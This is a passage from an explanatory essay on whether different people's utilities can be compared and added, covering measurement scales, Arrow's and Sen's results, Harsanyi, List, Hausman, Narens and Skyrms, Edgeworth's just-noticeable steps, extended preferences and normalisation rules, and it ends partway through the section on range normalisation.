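# Comparing Utilities Between People, and Whether Utilitarian Aggregation Survives Negative Utilities

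## What must be measured before utilities can be added?

Utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when people, taken together, fare better in it. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who popularised the view in 1789, wanted lawmakers to judge a policy by the sum of the pleasures and pains it causes. Applying the view means giving each person a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that person, and then adding up the numbers. Two lengths can be added because both are in metres, but it is much less clear what the common unit for utilities would be. A judgement that one person's utility level, gain or loss is larger than another's is called an interpersonal comparison, and economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether such judgements mean anything.

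Writers also use the word "utility" for different things. In most of economics, utility represents a person's preferences, so Ann's number for a concert is higher than her number for the cinema exactly when she would rather go to the concert. Bentham used the word for felt well-being, pleasure set against pain. Preference and felt well-being can differ, as when someone chooses to give a kidney to a stranger and feels worse for months. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, define utility more broadly still, as the goodness of a whole life for the person living it, which includes health, liberty and accomplishment as well as pleasure. They note that people's actual preferences may not match it because of irrationality, altruism or poor information. The arithmetic of scales is the same under all these definitions, but the evidence for comparing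 people differs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, comparisons are harder to justify for feelings, which only the person who has them can experience, than for the satisfaction of preferences.

### Order, distance and ratio

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946. Three of his types matter here, and they differ in how much information their numbers carry.

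An ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives street numbers as one example. Number 40 is further along the street than number 20, but we cannot infer that it is twice as far, or that the walk from 20 to 22 is as long as the walk from 40 to 42.

An interval scale measures the distances between items as well as their order. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two steps are equal on both scales. Ratios are not preserved, since 20 is double 10 but 68 is not double 50. The zero and the unit are both arbitrary, so replacing every number u on the scale with a·u + b, where a is positive, loses no information.

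A ratio scale has a meaningful zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. A two-kilogram object has twice the mass of a one-kilogram object, whether we measure them in kilograms or pounds.

A quantity can move from one type to another as people learn to measure it. Early thermoscopes showed that one thing was warmer than another, but not by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Joseph Black's work of about 1760 with making it possible to tell them apart from true thermometers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought that utility might change type in the same way, and they proposed measuring it through preferences between lotteries. Suppose Ann's utilities are 0 for an evening at home, 4 for the cinema and 10 for the concert. The step from cinema to concert is larger than the step from home to cinema, so she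 would rather toss a coin between the concert and staying at home, with an average utility of 5, than take the cinema for certain at 4. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi gives the general rule that her gain from A to A′ exceeds her gain from B to B′ exactly when she prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A.

The result is von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, which is measured on an interval scale. Doubling Ann's numbers and adding 32 gives 32, 40 and 52, which predict the same choices. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected that such numbers merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected the objection, but even if he was right, the procedure gives Ann and Ben separate scales, and nothing so far connects them.

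(Stevens's scheme has critics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use as a guide to data analysis. Welfare theory borrows something narrower, the list of rescalings that lose no information.)

### Levels and differences

Harsanyi imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot attend, and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this requires a difference comparison, which compares one friend's gain with another's. A level comparison is a judgement that one friend is happier than another. It does not answer the ticket question, because the happier friend may gain more or less from the concert. In symbols, a level comparison has the form U_Ann(x) ≥ U_Ben(y), and a difference comparison has the form U_Ann(x) − U_Ann(y) ≥ U_Ben(z) − U_Ben(w). Harsanyi thinks most comparisons people make in daily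 life are difference comparisons.

Someone who treats utility as ordinal can accept comparisons of levels and reject comparisons of differences, but this combination is inconsistent if utility is measured on an interval scale. Suppose Ann is as well off in one situation as Ben is in one of his, and the same is true of a second pair of situations, better for both. Then Ann and Ben gain equally by moving from their first situation to their second, which fixes the ratio between their units of utility.

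An example shows which comparisons a rule needs. Option A gives Ann a utility of 5 and Ben 2, while option B gives each of them 4. The sum rule ranks the options by total utility. Maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off person, ranks them by the lowest utility anyone has. Here is how rescaling the numbers affects both rankings.

| Rescaling | A (Ann, Ben) | B (Ann, Ben) | Sum rule | Maximin |
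|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2 | 4, 4 | B, 8 to 7 | B, 4 to 2 |
| Multiply Ann's numbers by 10 | 50, 2 | 40, 4 | A, 52 to 44 | B, 4 to 2 |
| Add 100 to Ben's numbers | 5, 102 | 4, 104 | B, 108 to 107 | A, 5 to 4 |
| Cube everyone's numbers | 125, 8 | 64, 64 | A, 133 to 128 | B, 64 to 8 |

Ann prefers A in every row and Ben prefers B. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten changes which option has the larger total, but it doesn't change her preferences, even between lotteries. Moving from A to B lowers Ann's original number by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so if we multiply Ann's numbers by k, A has the larger total whenever k is above 2. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether one of Ann's original units is worth more than two of Ben's, and we can't determine that from facts about Ann alone or Ben alone.

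Adding 100 to Ben's numbers doesn't change the sum rule's ranking, because both totals rise by the same amount. This is why Blackorby and colleagues can write that utilitarianism requires only interval-scale utilities with comparable gains and losses. It does not require knowing whether Ann is better off than Ben. Maximin does, so adding 100 to Ben's numbers reverses its ranking. Maximin's ranking happens not to change when Ann's numbers are multiplied by ten, but dividing them by ten would make A win, 0.5 to 0.4. Cubing everyone's numbers preserves every comparison of levels but distorts the differences, so it changes the sum rule's ranking but not maximin's.

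### Three definitions

A social welfare ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of lists of utilities, such as (5, 2) and (4, 4) above, with one number for each person. Complete means that the ordering ranks any two lists, ties allowed. Transitive means that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this a social-evaluation ordering. Using one assumes that only utility ultimately matters, so if each person is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes count as equally good, however else they differ.

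Under the Pareto principle, an option that is better for everyone is better overall. Under its strong form, an option that is better for some people and worse for none is also better overall. Neither form ranks A against B, because Ann and Ben disagree. The same problem arises with nearly every real policy, because some people lose from it.

An invariance condition requires a social ranking to stay the same when someone rescales utilities in ways held to carry no information. Each view of what the numbers mean gives a different condition. If the permitted rescalings turn each person's u into a·u + b, with the same a for everyone and a separate b for each person, the gap between two totals is multiplied by a, the b's cancel, and the sum rule meets the condition. If a can also differ from person to person, the sum rule violates the condition, as Ann's tenfold scale did. In *Social welfare functionals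 and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) concede that moral intuition is little help in judging an invariance condition directly, and they instead judge it by the rankings it permits once other conditions are in place.

### From Bentham's sum to Sen's framework

Bentham assumed that pleasures could be compared between people, and he proposed a unit of intensity, the faintest pleasure that anyone can distinguish as a pleasure. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that no observation could test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, and many economists came to work with preference orderings alone.

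Arrow started from there. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". In 1951 he asked what a society could do with nothing but its members' orderings of the options. His theorem concerns a finite group choosing among at least three options. No rule can turn every possible combination of individual orderings into a complete and transitive social ordering while meeting these conditions:

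- If everyone prefers x to y, the social ordering puts x above y. This is the Pareto principle.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, that is, a person whose strict preferences the social ordering follows whatever the others want.

The independence condition is the least obvious of these. A natural way to turn orderings into numbers is the Borda count, which with four options gives 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters in which z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who prefers x to z throughout, then reorders her other preferences, and x beats z by 52 to 51, although nobody has changed their mind about x and z. The points partly reflect the other options on the list, so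 they don't measure only strength of preference.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, proved in 1970 that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities do not help so long as each person's scale stays separate, even though they contain more than an order. Blackorby and Bossert explain that a social welfare ordering compares two lists at a time, so it uses just two of Ann's numbers, say 5 and 4. Suitable values of a and b can turn that pair into any other pair in the same order. For example, a = 50 and b = −200 turn it into 50 and 0. The size of the gap between Ann's numbers therefore carries no information, and only their order is left.

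A case with two people shows the conflict. Suppose we replace the ban on dictators with the stronger demand that swapping Ann's and Ben's utilities makes no difference. Then (5, 2) and (2, 5) are equally good. Now suppose we rescale only Ann's numbers, from u to 3u − 5, so her 5 becomes 10 and her 2 becomes 1. If the choice of scale carries no information, (10, 2) and (1, 5) are also equally good. By swapping again, (1, 5) is as good as (5, 1), so (10, 2) is as good as (5, 1). But both people are better off in (10, 2), so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. The demands contradict each other, and the only step any utilitarian would dispute is the free rescaling of Ann's numbers.

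Sen's framework makes that step an explicit choice. Its input is a utility function for each person instead of a bare ordering, together with an assumption about which rescalings lose nothing. Different assumptions leave room for different rules:

| Rescalings that lose no information | What one can compare between people | A rule this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing function, separate for each person | Nothing | Dictatorship |
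| a·u + b, with a and b separate for each person | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| One increasing function, the same for everyone | Levels | Maximin |
| a·u + b, with a shared and b separate | Differences | The sum rule |
| a·u + b, with a and b shared | Levels and differences | The sum rule or maximin |
| Separate increasing functions that leave zero at zero | Who is above or below zero | Counting the people below zero |
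| a·u, with a shared | Levels, differences and position relative to zero | Some rules that give extra weight to the worse-off |

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, when both levels and differences of utility can be compared between three or more people, only two kinds of ordering satisfy certain further conditions. These include the strong Pareto principle, equal treatment of persons, a mild aversion to inequality, and indifference to the utilities of people whom a choice does not affect. One kind ranks outcomes by total utility, though it may break ties in another way. The other is leximin, which is maximin with ties between the worst-off settled by comparing the next-worst-off, and so on upwards.

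When the aim is to evaluate welfare rather than run an election, *Social Choice Theory* attributes Arrow's result to a lack of interpersonal comparability. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further and blames Arrow and most of his profession for an "unnecessary and unnatural interpretation" of the theorem, which discouraged many economists from working on social welfare at all. The criticism seems fair as a point of logic, because anyone who allows comparisons of gains and losses can add utilities without running into Arrow's contradiction.

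Sen's framework specifies the information that each rule for combining utilities uses, but leaves open whether that information exists. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that before the framework can rank anything, an observer has to pick utility functions that are already comparable, and that thoroughly rational observers may pick different ones. The framework also identifies rules that depend on where zero lies, which an interval scale leaves arbitrary. We therefore need to know whether anyone can compare utilities between people, and on what basis. We also need to know which ways of combining utilities fail once zero has a meaning and some people fall below it.

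## Is there a fact about who gains more?

Suppose a hospital ward has one dose of painkiller left for two patients, Ann and Ben, who have just had the same operation. Each rates their pain from 0 to 10. The dose would lower Ann's rating from 8 to 4 and Ben's from 5 to 2. If a point means the same for both, Ann gains more, and a utilitarian would give her the dose. But is there any fact about how Ann's points compare with Ben's, and could a doctor know it? Utility here means felt well-being, though some of the arguments below are about preferences instead.

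### Robbins and the hidden multiplier

Lionel Robbins criticized an argument for redistribution made by economists such as Arthur Pigou. They held that an extra dollar matters less to a person as that person gets richer, and concluded that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a progressive income tax raises total utility. Robbins objected, as *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* recounts, that this conclusion rests on comparing different people's utilities. The premise is only about one person at two incomes. It could be true even if rich people felt everything more intensely than poor people, in which case the conclusion might be false.

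List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Robbins's argument that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind. On Robbins's view, a doctor who gives Ann the dose because she gains more is making a value judgement.

The economist William Stanley Jevons had already explained why watching people's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. He wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but if the ratio was the same for every kind of feeling, "we should never be able to discover the difference". If Ben were unusually sensitive only to pain, he would give up more money or more evenings out to avoid it, and his choices would reveal his sensitivity. But if all his pleasures and pains are a thousand times stronger than Ann's, he makes the same trade-offs as he would otherwise. He also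 still calls his pain a 5, because the worst pain he can imagine is a thousand times worse than the worst Ann can imagine.

Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, quote a reply from the economist I. M. D. Little. Little argued that anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence that other people have minds must also accept it as evidence of what state those minds are in. In his view, calling a man habitually miserable compares him with other people, since it can't mean that he is more miserable than he usually is. Little thought it nonsense to suggest that a man might be the happiest of men if he always looks and acts miserable and everyone who knows him well agrees that he is.

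This is convincing for extreme cases, such as whether Ann is in more pain than a visitor reading a newspaper. It helps the doctor less with Ann and Ben, who are both in pain and would both get some relief, because a word like "miserable" describes roughly how bad someone feels, but not how much they would gain.

### Harsanyi's shared psychology

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that, as a matter of method, we shouldn't assume a hidden difference between two people who behave alike in every relevant way we can observe. He called such a difference "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". On this view, we have no more reason to believe that Ben feels everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann than to believe that he feels nothing at all. Observation can't rule out either idea, but we have no reason to believe them.

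People don't all behave alike, of course. Harsanyi deals with this by writing person i's utility in situation A as

U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i)

where A_i is the position i occupies, including the resources available, and R_i lists the characteristics that explain i's tastes, such as genes, education and life experience. V stands for the psychological laws that turn these into utility, and it is the same function for everyone. If Ben has taken opioids for years and the dose does less for him, that goes into R_Ben. The doctor estimates V for each patient with and without the dose, then compares the two gains.

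Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and will make significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultures, but he denies that this makes the comparisons meaningless. He expects the least trouble with ordinary goods and calamities, which presumably include pain after surgery. His hard case is an esoteric school of abstract art, whose admirers may enjoy it enormously or may be deceiving themselves, and an outsider can't tell which.

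V is the same for everyone only because Harsanyi assumes that R_i captures every difference between people. If Ben were a thousand times as sensitive, that would be part of R_Ben, but nobody could detect it. The argument therefore relies on the rule against postulating undetectable differences. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the sceptic's reply to that rule: "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". A sceptical doctor can refuse to assume any ratio between Ben's feelings and Ann's, including one to one.

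### How far evidence goes

List thinks that economists have confused the question of whether the evidence logically implies a comparison with the question of whether comparison is possible at all. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits it without implying it. It is indeterminate only if there is also no fact of the matter. List takes this distinction from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that physics is underdetermined by all possible observations but not indeterminate. So even if Robbins is right that no observation settles how Ben's points compare with Ann's, there could still be a fact about it.

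List then imagines better evidence than any doctor will ever have. Knowing all of Ann's and Ben's preferences, even between lotteries, leaves the ratio between their units open. So he adds a physical reading, perhaps of neural activity or facial expression, that rises with the size of each person's gain:

reading = ψ(gain)

Here ψ is the function that converts a felt gain into a reading. Even with perfect readings, we can compare the two patients' gains only if ψ is the same for both. We could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten without contradicting any observation, by supposing that his body shows a tenth as much for each unit of feeling. If we rule that out, the ratio between the two patients' units is fixed and we can say who gains more.

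A realist rules out the possibility that people in the same physical state feel differently, because they believe feelings depend on physical states in the same way in everyone. A pragmatist like Harsanyi rules it out because assuming such differences is bad method. List argues that the pragmatic reason is enough to make comparison possible, and supports this with Quine's example of translation. A linguist hears a speaker say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either fits everything the speaker does if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation. People still translate, and when another English speaker says "rabbit", we take the word to mean what we mean by it because that is the simplest translation.

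List's other proposal is to stipulate, on moral grounds, that going from a fixed state of deprivation to a fixed state of plenty is an equal gain for everyone. This requires no physical measurements and is one of several ways to put people's utilities on a common scale.

These arguments show that a doctor can compare Ann with Ben without choosing arbitrarily, but I doubt that is all a utilitarian wants. A doctor who follows the readings is right about who gains more if ψ is in fact the same for everyone, but if treating it as the same is only the simplest convention, she is just being consistent, and the patient she turns away may have had more to gain. Adopting the moral stipulation also concedes a good deal to Robbins, because it starts from a value judgement.

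### When utility means preference satisfaction

List's argument applies to utility as a mental state. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that we have to choose what to compare before we can ask whether the comparison is meaningful or possible, and many economists would choose preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that this choice leads to serious problems. The Effective Altruism Forum has a detailed summary of the paper, written by a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The person who posted the summary reports that Hausman thought it accurate.

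According to that summary, Hausman takes the preference view literally. Ann's preference is satisfied when the world is the way she prefers, whatever she feels about it. Comparing her with Ben then means comparing how high the actual outcome stands in each person's own ranking. If we know only the order of the outcomes, we can identify the top and the bottom, but we can't say how high anything in between stands. Counting the outcomes above and below doesn't help, because there is no correct way to count them, and lotteries make the number infinite. Any count would also depend on what each person can imagine, which is morally irrelevant.

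Harsanyi's V doesn't help either. Psychological laws may explain why someone with Ben's upbringing has Ben's preferences, but they don't measure how well satisfied those preferences are compared with Ann's. A theory of feelings can't provide that measure, because on this view well-being doesn't consist of feelings.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities help with comparisons between people only if they have an upper and a lower limit. If they do, Hausman thinks the only correct method is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone 1 at the top of their ranking and 0 at the bottom. Other writers had defended the rule as fair. Hausman instead argues that when two people are both at the bottom, neither has their preferences satisfied to any extent, so neither person's preferences can be less satisfied than the other's.

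The rule can give odd answers about the painkiller. Suppose Ben has conceived of far better and far worse lives than Ann has, so the dose moves him from 0.60 to 0.61 and her from 0.60 to 0.64. Under the rule, Ann gains four times as much, however much either of them is suffering. Hausman accepts that the rule has implausible results, but he blames the preference view for them and concludes that well-being is not preference satisfaction. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), he says this holds even for informed and rational preferences.

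List's description of the 1995 paper sounds like the reverse. He says it argues that comparisons are impossible *unless* utility is preference satisfaction. But he adds that Hausman doesn't think preference satisfaction is the morally relevant notion utilitarians need, so the two accounts agree only about the preference view. According to the forum's summary, Hausman accepts that people compare each other's welfare in ordinary life and doubts only that they are comparing preference satisfaction.

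In a 1996 reply that shares Hausman's title, Ruth Weintraub argues that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only method. She also objects to his assumption that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because she thinks this assumption would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

### Agreement without comparability

Narens and Luce show that two people could agree completely about whose preference is stronger without their judgments reflecting any fact. Many people believe in interpersonal comparisons because they seem to make them successfully. For example, one spouse gives up an evening out because staying in "means more" to the other, and as two people get to know each other, they agree more often about whose preference is stronger.

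In their model, Ann has her own utilities and a guess at Ben's, and Ben has his own and a guess at Ann's. Say that relief is worth 4 to Ann on her scale and 3 to Ben on his. Each compares their own number with their guess at the other's:

| Exchange rate they have settled on | Ann compares | Ben compares | They agree that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Ben's points equals one of Ann's | her 4 with his 3 | her 4 with his 3 | Ann's preference is stronger |
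| One of Ben's points equals two of Ann's | her 4 with his 6 | her 2 with his 3 | Ben's preference is stronger |

Nobody disagrees in either row, and the underlying utilities are the same in both. In general, if Ann models Ben's utility as g(u_Ben) and Ben models Ann's as g⁻¹(u_Ann), they agree about every case for any increasing function g. If they also judge which pairs of benefits are best for them jointly by adding utilities, and agree about that too, g must have the form g(u) = a·u + b. But this still leaves a undetermined, and a is the exchange rate between their units, which the sum rule requires.

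The g a couple reaches may depend on accidents. Ann might announce her ranking and Ben accept it, so that her first guess determines g. Narens and Luce also built a model in which both people adjust, and the same experiences in a different order led to a different agreement. They conjecture that this is common.

Narens and Luce propose a test with three people. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that one of his points is worth two of hers, and Ben and Cara agree that one of Cara's is worth three of Ben's. If these rates reflect real comparisons, Ann and Cara should independently agree that one of Cara's points is worth six of Ann's. Narens and Luce predict that such pairs usually won't. Their evidence is the common experience of introducing two friends who fail to get on, which is weak because people can clash for many reasons. Even a proper experiment would be hard to interpret. If the rates didn't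 multiply correctly, the pairs might have misjudged a real ratio, and if the rates did multiply correctly, the reason might be that all three people share a culture. The model does show that agreement by itself is poor evidence of a fact about who gains more.

Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms went further in their 2020 book *The Pursuit of Happiness*. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, quote their view that "multiple conventions are possible, and none is truer than another". Narens and Skyrms suggest that people deliberate openly and agree on an exchange rate, then use it to measure and add up how much each person gets from a resource. (They also offer a method that needs no rate, which is to multiply utilities.) On the ward, the patients would first agree how Ben's points convert into Ann's, and the doctor would then apply that rate. The rate would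 depend partly on the patients' goodwill or their readiness to exploit each other, which seems a serious drawback if the doctor wanted to know who was suffering more.

Browning and Veit struggle to make sense of the claim that there is no truth about the relative intensity of two people's experiences. They think shared anatomy and evolutionary history could ground such truths, even if science can't yet measure them. This shared biology gives some support to the realist's belief that ψ is the same in everyone, and makes a thousandfold difference between Ann and Ben seem unlikely. It gives less support to an exact one-to-one rate, because people's bodies still vary.

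Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), in their review of *The Pursuit of Happiness*, object more directly. They argue that some comparisons are plainly true. For example, someone who feels pleasure feels more pleasure than someone who feels displeasure. Some comparisons of gains also follow from comparisons of levels alone. Suppose the dose would leave either patient free of pain, and that without it Ann would be in agony and Ben would have a mild ache. Ann would start lower than Ben and finish level with him, so we don't need an exchange rate to know that she would gain more. The original case is harder because Ann both starts and finishes lower than Ben.

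For harder cases, Bykvist and Gustafsson mention an approach from the philosopher John Broome, which compares types of life instead of people. It assumes that a type of life is equally good for whoever lives it, presumably counting the person's psychology as part of the life. We then rank lotteries over types of life by how good they are for the person living them. Ann gains more from the dose than Ben if a 50/50 lottery between her life with it and his life without it is better than a 50/50 lottery between her life without it and his life with it. This applies the lottery test for one person's gains across two people. Narens and Skyrms could reply that the ranking of lives is itself a convention, but Bykvist and Gustafsson say that this would need an argument and that the book doesn't offer one.

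I think these replies refute the claim that all comparisons are conventional, but the facts about who gains more may be rough. Suppose we could learn from biology and behaviour only that one of Ben's points is worth between half and twice one of Ann's. If Ben stood to gain one point and Ann four, Ann would gain more at any rate in that range. If Ben stood to gain three points instead, his gain would be worth between 1.5 and 6 of Ann's points, so we couldn't tell whether it was larger than her gain of four. The doctor would then need either better evidence or a scale chosen on other grounds.

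## How can two people's utilities be put on one scale?

To add Ann's relief to Ben's, the doctor needs an exchange rate between their units, but the patients' ratings don't provide one. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to set this rate. Some are meant to measure how people's gains really compare, while others are meant to give a scale that treats people fairly.

### Counting noticeable steps

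In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, much like Bentham's faintest pleasure. He borrowed the method from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. An experimenter might hand someone two weights and ask which is heavier. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference in weight at which she answers correctly a fixed share of the time, typically 75%. Edgeworth's principle was that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable" (quoted in Argenziano and Gilboa 2018, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*). By this measure, if the painkiller takes Ann through twelve noticeable steps of relief and Ben through nine, Ann gains more.

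Textbook models of preference leave this information out, because they assume that indifference is transitive. The psychologist Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that nobody can taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. Someone may be indifferent between n grains and n + 1 grains for every n, and still care a great deal whether her coffee has no sugar or two spoonfuls. In Luce's model, a person has a utility function u and a threshold δ, and she prefers x to y exactly when

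u(x) − u(y) > δ

We can multiply her utilities by ten if we also multiply δ by ten, but the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. Edgeworth wanted to compare that number between people.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived the sum rule from these steps in 1975. His main axiom is that x is better than y if at least half the people perceivably prefer x and nobody perceivably prefers y. (He words it slightly differently for an odd number of people.) Suppose there are four people, and let one unit be the largest change in utility that a person fails to notice. If Ann and Ben each gain slightly more than one unit while Cara and Dan each lose one, the outcome is better by Ng's axiom. If Ann and Ben each gain one unit while Cara and Dan each lose slightly more than one, it is worse. As long as the value of an outcome changes smoothly with people's utilities, gains and losses of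 exactly one unit must leave it the same. Now make two changes of that kind in a row:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change makes the outcome better or worse, so Ann's gain of two units exactly makes up for Dan's loss of two. This works for any pair of people at any starting levels, so only the total matters, at least for changes of this size.

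Argenziano and Gilboa think that an axiom about counting people comes close to assuming addition. They instead adopt the axiom that when only one person's goods change, society prefers the change if and only if that person does, and is indifferent if she can't notice it. From this they derive a sum in which each person's utility is divided by that person's δ, and they call the result weighted utilitarianism. Ng replies that it is the same as his unweighted sum, in which everyone's δ is already one. He also points out that their axiom makes sense only if people care only about their own consumption, while his has no such restriction.

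Ng also disagrees with Argenziano and Gilboa about unnoticed losses. By Ng's axiom, taking a cent from Ben and giving it to Ann is an improvement if Ann notices the gain and Ben doesn't notice the loss. Argenziano and Gilboa say this feels like deception. Ng answers that the same transfer also raises the sum they derive, provided it has no other bad effects, and he seems to be right.

Counting noticeable steps gives sensible answers in some everyday cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between her car and the shop when other people don't, so she should get the nearest space. An extra dollar a day buys a loaf of bread for someone with nothing, but someone who already spends $500 a day would hardly notice it. This gives some empirical content to the case for progressive taxation that Robbins attacked.

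It seems less fair in an example about wine. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine dividing an exquisite bottle and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a novice. The connoisseur notices many steps between the two wines, so she gets the better bottle, although she may have refined her palate only because she was rich enough to practise. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that the novice could learn too, and that giving him some of the good wine now might increase society's total of noticeable steps over the years, but this only helps novices who are able to learn.

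A more basic problem is that noticing finer steps need not mean feeling more. Ann might distinguish twenty levels of pain between none and unbearable, and Ben only ten, even if unbearable pain is equally bad for both of them. Under Edgeworth's unit, her unbearable pain would then count twice as much as his. We can find out by experiment how many steps each person distinguishes, but not whether the steps are equally valuable. Edgeworth himself called their equality a first principle incapable of proof.

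### Imagining being someone else

Another approach is to ask people to compare whole lives. Ann could rank four options: being herself or being Ben, each with or without the dose. Being Ben includes having his tastes and his sensitivity to pain. Philosophers call preferences over such options extended preferences. If Ann would rather be Ben without the dose than herself without it, she has made a level comparison. Her preferences between lotteries over such lives yield difference comparisons, just as preferences between ordinary lotteries do for one person.

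*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) defends asking whether Ann would prefer to be Ben, which may look like nonsense because Ann can't be Ben. It compares such preferences with beliefs about who one is. In a story by the philosopher John Perry, he is in a supermarket and knows that somebody is spilling sugar, but doesn't realise that it is him. When he does realise, he learns something about his own place in the world, and this makes him straighten the sack in his cart. Preferences can also be about one's place in the world, and people often prefer things that they know won't happen.

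But Ann and Ben may rank these lives differently. Harsanyi thought that everyone's extended preferences would agree once the description of each life included whatever had caused the person's tastes. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example Greaves and Lederman take from him, Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil values high earnings more. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would rather be the banker. Describing the upbringings more fully doesn't remove the disagreement, because Olga and Neil still judge both lives by the values their upbringings gave them.

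We would then need a rule for combining different people's extended preferences, which brings back difficulties like the ones in Arrow's theorem. Greaves and Lederman argue that there is a further problem even if we find a reasonable rule. Suppose that Ann and Ben would each rather live in town than in the country. Everyone, including Ann and Ben, would also rather be Ann in the country than Ben in town, and would rather be Ben in the country than Ann in town. If well-being depends on preferences, we should follow Ann's preferences about her own life and Ben's about his, and we should also follow preferences that everybody shares. But this gives

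Ann in town > Ann in the country > Ben in town > Ben in the country > Ann in town

which is a circle, so it can't be a ranking of who is better off.

The circle arises only because Ann would rather be Ben in the country than Ben in town, although Ben prefers the town. Olga might feel the same way about bankers, and think so little of their preferences that she would want them frustrated if she had them. We could rule this out by saying that a rational and informed person never prefers the worse of two lives. But then, whenever two such people have opposite preferences about a pair of lives, neither life can be better and they can't be equally good. In a country of any size, one such person who regards education as bad would be enough to stop us calling a life with more education better than an otherwise identical life with less.

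The remaining option is to require everyone's preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. That restores agreement, but the preferences were supposed to determine those facts, so neither can be settled first. Greaves and Lederman conclude that people who equate well-being with preference satisfaction should find another basis for comparing well-being between people.

### Worst is 0 and best is 1

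Range normalisation, which Hausman calls the zero-one rule, replaces each of a person's utilities u with

(u − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If we choose this rule because it seems fair, we could choose other rules for the same reason. Sen objected in 1970 that we could just as fairly set everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, writing about moral theories instead of people, asked why we shouldn't equalise the gap between the average option and the best one.

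Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare these rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and recommend giving everyone's utilities the same variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging their squared distances from the mean.

Suppose there are four options, P, Q, R and S. Ann's utilities for them are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0, 1 and 1. This is what the sum rule gives under each normalisation:

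| What we equalise | P | Q | R | S | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between worst and best | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | P, R and S tie |
| Sum of utilities, with the worst at 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | P |
| Gap between average and best | 1.33 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | R and S tie |
| Variance, set to 1 | 2.31 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | P |

All four rules treat Ann and Ben by the same procedure, so equal treatment doesn't tell us which rule to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's and Sepielli's rules because, under them, reversing a person's preferences changes how much influence she has. With Sen's rule, the gap between Ann's best and worst options is 1. If her preferences were reversed, so that she liked Q, R and S equally and hated P, the gap would be a third.

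Range normalisation passes that test, but its results depend heavily on which options we include. When there are only two options, everybody gets 1 for the one they prefer and 0 for the other, so it amounts to a majority vote. In our earlier example, Ann has 5 and Ben has 2 under option A, and both have 4 under option B, so range normalisation makes A and B tie. If we add an option C that gives Ann 4 and Ben −96, Ben's range becomes 100 points wide, and his preference for B over A counts for only 0.02 instead of 1. A then beats B by 1.98 to 1.00, even though nobody prefers C to A or B.

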